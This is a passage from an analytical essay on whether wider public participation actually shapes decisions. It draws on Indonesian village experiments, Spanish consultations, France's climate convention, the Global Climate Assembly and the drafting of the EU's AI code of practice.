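| Share of accepted amendments ÷ share of attendees | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The donors could correctly report that attendance doubled, and a critic could correctly reply that uptake fell by more than half. The ratio in the last row would be 1 if the group's share of accepted amendments matched its share of attendees. It fell from 0.25 to 0.15 because the group's attendance grew much faster than its accepted amendments did. That doesn't mean the grants did harm, because the group got one more amendment accepted than before.

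To estimate the grants' influence, an evaluator would have to compare the six amendments the group won on the second standard with the number it would have won without the grants. If that number is five, the 40 extra trips added one amendment. At €2,500 a trip, the earlier estimate for an African participant travelling to Geneva, that amendment cost €100,000. But perhaps companies lobbied harder over the second standard, and the group would have won only two amendments without the grants. In that case, the grants added four amendments at €25,000 each.

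The amendments may also differ greatly in importance. One that makes companies test speech recognition in Makhuwa matters more than five that clarify definitions. An evaluator could ask experts to grade the importance of each amendment without telling them who proposed it.

### Two experiments in Indonesian villages

Olken's voting experiment took place in a government programme in which each village proposed two small projects, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. Thirty-two villages chose their projects at meetings, as usual. In the other 17, selected at random, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. An average of 807 people voted, or 79% of those eligible, while about 48 attended a typical meeting. Voting took about ten minutes and a meeting about three hours.

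| Type of project chosen | General: meeting | General: vote | Women's: meeting | Women's: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 61% | 59% | 32% | 47% |
| Water or sanitation | 13% | 12% | 26% | 35% |
| Irrigation | 19% | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Other | 6% | 6% | 13% | 6% |

The vote hardly changed the type of general project, but it favoured more central and less populous hamlets. The types of women's project changed more, but with so few villages the differences could be due to chance. The clearest change for women was that the vote moved their projects to poorer hamlets. Weaker evidence suggests that the vote also moved the type of project closer to what village leaders wanted.

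Olken suggests that these two effects have the same cause. The list of options came from small hamlet meetings, which worked the same way in both groups of villages. If leaders dominated those meetings in the poorest hamlets, poor women could vote for a project close to home, but they could only choose among the types of project that others had listed. To gain more influence, they would also need to help write the list.

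The vote raised villagers' satisfaction far more than it changed which projects were chosen. The share who said the project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and the share willing to contribute labour, money or food rose by 17 points. These gains remained after Olken controlled for the type and location of the project. Only women voted on the women's project, and only women became more satisfied with it. People apparently valued having a vote for its own sake. An AI company might therefore win a good deal of public approval by holding a vote on a list of options it had written itself.

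An earlier experiment, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), tested whether wider participation reduces theft from village road projects. Officials had to account for their spending at public meetings, but usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, most of them from the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides whom to invite.

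The study covered 608 villages. In about a third of them, selected at random, the organisers sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. Another third received the same invitations with an anonymous comment form, which villagers returned to a sealed box. A member of the project staff then read a summary of the comments aloud at the meeting. In a separate lottery, some villages were told that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%.

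To measure the results without relying on anyone's opinion, Olken had engineers dig holes in the finished roads to see how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. The engineers then estimated what each road should have cost and compared that with the official accounts. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the forms brought in hundreds of comments in each village. Villagers discussed corruption a little more openly, but neither measure detectably reduced total missing spending. Guaranteed audits reduced it by eight percentage points.

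Participation did work in two narrower ways. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of spending. Workers know whether they have been paid and have a strong reason to complain, while few people will spend an evening arguing about materials. The comment forms also reduced missing spending, but only where schools handed out all of them, which prevented village officials from steering them to their supporters.

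The same division probably applies to AI companies. People who label data can tell whether a company kept its promise about their pay, but not whether it ran the safety tests it described. Auditors with access to the company's records would be better placed to check that.

### What happened to citizens' proposals

Outside experiments, the best evidence on uptake comes from Spain. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues followed proposals from 39 local consultations held between 2007 and 2011, including participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of the town's money. The sample contained 611 proposals from 25 municipalities, according to a paper on the project's methods by Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith. The researchers checked documents and held 162 interviews to find out what the authorities had done by 2014.

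Local governments had fully carried out 36% of the proposals. They had changed or partly carried out another 32% and rejected or dropped the rest. The table shows how a proposal's chance of being fully carried out depended on the proposal and the process, according to the study's statistical model.

| | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
| Politicians and officials both strongly supported it | 46% |
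| One or both did not | 17% |
| Low cost | 49% |
| High cost | 24% |
| Fitted existing policy | 42% |
| Challenged existing policy | 26% |
| Came from a participatory budget | 51% |
| Came from another kind of process | 30% |

Font and colleagues conclude that authorities picked the proposals that suited them, and that many of the successful ones would probably have happened anyway. In the earlier formula, $b$ is large for a cheap idea that the mayor already likes. The 17% may therefore be a better measure of citizens' influence than the 36%, although even an idea without strong support might have gone ahead for other reasons.

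The true overall uptake may have been lower, because the sample probably missed some of the worst consultations, which left few records. Many interviewees worked for the local authority, and officials looking back several years may remember supporting whatever succeeded. That would exaggerate the importance of their support.

Proposals from consultations that had facilitators, outside consultants and good information for participants had a 45% chance of being carried out in full, compared with 24% for proposals from consultations with none of the three. Good facilitation may make governments more willing to listen, but governments that already intend to listen are also more likely to pay for it.

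France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how much the measured uptake of proposals can depend on who does the counting and when. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 residents, chosen by lot, how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially fair way. He promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter". In June 2020 they delivered 149, many of them drafted with help from lawyers, and he accepted all but three, an uptake of 98%.

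By early 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% of the proposals as adopted unchanged, 37% as altered and 53% as rejected. The government's count was much more favourable. Members of the convention gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Much of the disagreement was about the altered proposals. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most of the routes. An evaluator could count this as a success, because France did restrict flights, or as a failure, because few flights stopped. It would be more informative to estimate how much each proposal would cut emissions in its original and altered forms.

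### A hundred people and a climate summit

The 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis was the first citizens' assembly to recruit worldwide. Its 100 members, from 49 countries, spent 68 hours over 11 weeks discussing how humanity could respond to the crisis fairly and effectively. The campaigners and researchers who organised it wanted to present the result at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

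An algorithm first picked 100 points on the map at random, with more points in densely populated areas, so China and India got 18 each and the United States five. Near each point, a local organisation known as a community host found four to six candidates. A lottery then selected one person per point, so that the whole group matched the world's population on gender, age, education and views on climate change. The hosts helped members with internet access, translation and technical problems, and the members were paid.

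*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), shows that this brought in people whom most assemblies miss. About 32% of members had never attended school or had left before age 12, almost exactly the world average. Only 60% considered climate change a global crisis, also close to the world average.

The method was less random than it sounds. Some hosts recruited friends, colleagues or people from their language classes, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. Lockdowns made it hard to knock on doors, and one host in Latin America said that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous. The lottery also happened to miss the Pacific islands and Haiti, among the places most exposed to climate change.

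A balanced membership did not produce an equally wide discussion. Although 32% of members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, Curato and colleagues heard no climate denial in the small groups they studied. They also heard no fundamental criticism of capitalism and little about adapting to a hotter climate, a pressing matter for many poor countries. The experts who chose the learning materials had favoured action possible within five years. Members also tended to treat the facilitators as teachers and the experts' recorded talks as lessons, which may have discouraged disagreement.

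The assembly had very little visible effect on COP26. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the assembly's declaration, and that governments seldom mentioned it. The UN Secretary-General, the president of COP26 and Scotland's first minister all praised the project, but their praise did not commit anyone to its recommendations.

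The organisers released the declaration late, on the first day of the conference, after governments had spent months preparing their positions. Members approved a revised version five weeks after the conference ended. The organisers had received their funding late and knew few people in the negotiations. They had also chosen not to seek formal endorsement from the UN climate body, because they feared that powerful institutions would take over. They expected coal to be a major topic in Glasgow but did not suggest that members discuss it, because they wanted members to set their own agenda.

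Conway-Lamb and colleagues argue that an assembly can stay independent while working with the institutions it wants to influence, for example by discussing items already on those institutions' agendas. This seems right, but they base the argument on one assembly that had several other problems.

Members' own views were consistent with the evaluators' verdict. About 70% of those who answered the first survey expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference, and just over half thought so after COP26. Even that seems optimistic given the official record, but members may have been thinking of the effect on their communities or of other assemblies that might follow.

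Mellier and Wilson (2023), who were both involved in the first assembly, argue in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* for making it permanent. A permanent assembly could build relationships with negotiators and return to a proposal year after year, as the small island states did with compensation for climate losses. In 2024 the Iswe Foundation announced a successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly for People and Planet, timed to coincide with Brazil's presidency of the climate talks in 2025 and 2026. According to Conway-Lamb and colleagues, Brazil's government was a partner in the plan. This gave the new assembly a link to the negotiations that the first one lacked, although being a partner doesn't oblige the government to adopt the assembly's proposals.

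### A thousand participants and thirteen drafters

The closest example in AI governance is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document these models, respect copyright, and control serious risks from the most powerful ones. The code, which companies can choose whether to sign, sets out in detail how they can comply.

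Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the process in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, led four working groups and published three drafts for comment. The final version came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Participants could join online meetings and send written comments, but had no vote on the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory, the lobbying watchdog that examined membership of the EU's AI standards committee, and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which gave them much better access than other participants had. In the large meetings, other participants could do little more than submit questions and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

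The AI Act itself distinguishes between the two groups, allowing the EU's AI Office to invite model developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The separate workshops also had a practical purpose. Only developers know some details of how they test their models, and the code would achieve little if they all refused to sign. But the drafters could have published a record of each workshop, including the changes the companies requested.

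A dispute over large-scale discrimination shows what such a record could settle. The first draft listed it among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they might consider. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group with similar concerns about risks to reliable information, left the process in protest. The final code requires companies to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models pose other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

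Meta and Google had complained publicly that the code went beyond the law, so the change in the third draft is consistent with company influence. The experts may also have decided on their own that discrimination was better handled elsewhere in the AI Act. Tracing the text shows when the change happened but not why. A researcher would need the comments on each draft and the workshop notes to see who asked for it, and would still have to ask the drafters what convinced them.

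Access also did not give the companies everything they wanted. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A full account of company influence would also have to include the rules the drafters left out in the hope of getting those signatures.

### Do wider meetings agree on less?

Including more people may make agreement harder. If every government has a veto and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting a clause, the clause has an 82% chance of passing among 20 governments and a 14% chance among 193. Including more people may instead leave only vague statements that nobody objects to. One member of the Global Assembly dismissed its declaration as "just one more great declaration of intent".

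But the veto causes the problem in this calculation. If a two-thirds majority were enough, the same clause would almost certainly pass among all 193. Organisers can therefore let many people speak and propose wording without giving each of them a veto, as the EU did with its code.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, lets people from outside government vote as well as speak. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's yearly conference, and each delegate votes individually. Treaties need a two-thirds majority. The conference has adopted more than 190 since 1919, so including opposing interests has not prevented detailed agreements. Governments can decide not to ratify a treaty, however, which makes it easier to vote for one.

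Agreements reached in small groups can also fail later. In Copenhagen in 2009, five governments wrote the main climate text, but the full conference refused to adopt it. The Bletchley Park summit, which had a short guest list, did not lead to binding rules on AI either. A wider meeting may reveal disagreements early, while drafters can still address them, that might otherwise emerge only when governments or companies have to comply.

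Wider participation has drawbacks when the work is urgent or highly technical. For example, a committee may need to fix a dangerous error in a testing standard within weeks, which leaves no time for a year of consultation. It could issue a temporary correction and consult people before making it permanent.

### Seats, replies and delegated decisions

Reserving places among the people who write the text is one way to turn attendance into influence. Olken cites research from India suggesting that reserving local government positions for women brings public projects closer to women's preferences. A similar arrangement has lasted in an international body, the ILO. An AI standards committee could give a trade union, a disability group and users from poorer countries places in its drafting group, pay them to prepare, and let them record alternative wording that the full committee must consider.

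A single reserved seat might achieve little. In the American discussion experiment, when groups decided by majority rule, a lone woman among four men spoke much less than the men did. A lone campaigner among engineers could face the same difficulty. The organisation that chooses who fills the seat also gains power, as donors do when they choose who receives a travel grant.

Requiring the organisers to reply to proposals would take less work. They would have to say whether they accepted each main proposal, where it appears in the text, and why they changed or rejected it. They could answer similar submissions together, so the 1,532 sent to the first UN Dialogue would not each need a separate reply. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent system of citizens' assemblies requires politicians to discuss its recommendations in parliament and explain any rejections.

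Replies can easily become a formality. US federal agencies have a stronger duty to reply. They must respond to significant public comments on a proposed regulation, and a court can strike the regulation down if they ignore a serious objection. The UN Dialogue and most AI companies face no such penalty. Still, published reasons would help researchers distinguish proposals that changed a decision from those that matched an existing plan, provided the organisers had also published that plan.

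Nobody seems to have run a randomised experiment on a duty to reply, though an AI company easily could. It could group submissions by topic, promise a public reply on a randomly chosen half of the topics, and ask outside reviewers which proposals changed the company's rules. If staff took more care with the topics that required a reply, proposals on those topics should have more effect.

Delegating the decision gives participants the most influence over it, because the organisers can no longer choose which results to adopt. The Austrian heiress's council did this with €25 million, and Spain's participatory budgets did it with money towns had already set aside. Proposals from those budgets did much better than others, though part of the gap may be because governments delegate only decisions they don't mind losing control of. The Indonesian vote also shows that whoever writes the options keeps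 some power over the decision.

Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews what people may post on Meta's platforms, already combines delegated decisions with a duty to reply. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader policy recommendations require only a reply within 60 days. A chatbot developer could likewise let a citizens' assembly make the final decision on a limited question, such as how a model should handle graphic fiction by default, and promise a reasoned reply on everything else. The assembly would need to help write the options, and the developer would have to state the legal and technical limits before the assembly began.

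Governments are unlikely to delegate decisions about international AI rules, but they could delegate decisions about some of the money for access to AI. A regional panel could decide whether to spend a fixed sum on computing time or on speech recordings in neglected languages. If Amélia, the invented radio organiser from Mozambique, persuaded the panel to choose recordings in Makhuwa, they would be funded whether or not a co-chair mentioned them in a summary. Donors would have to commit the money before the panel met, so that they could not withdraw it if they disliked the choice.
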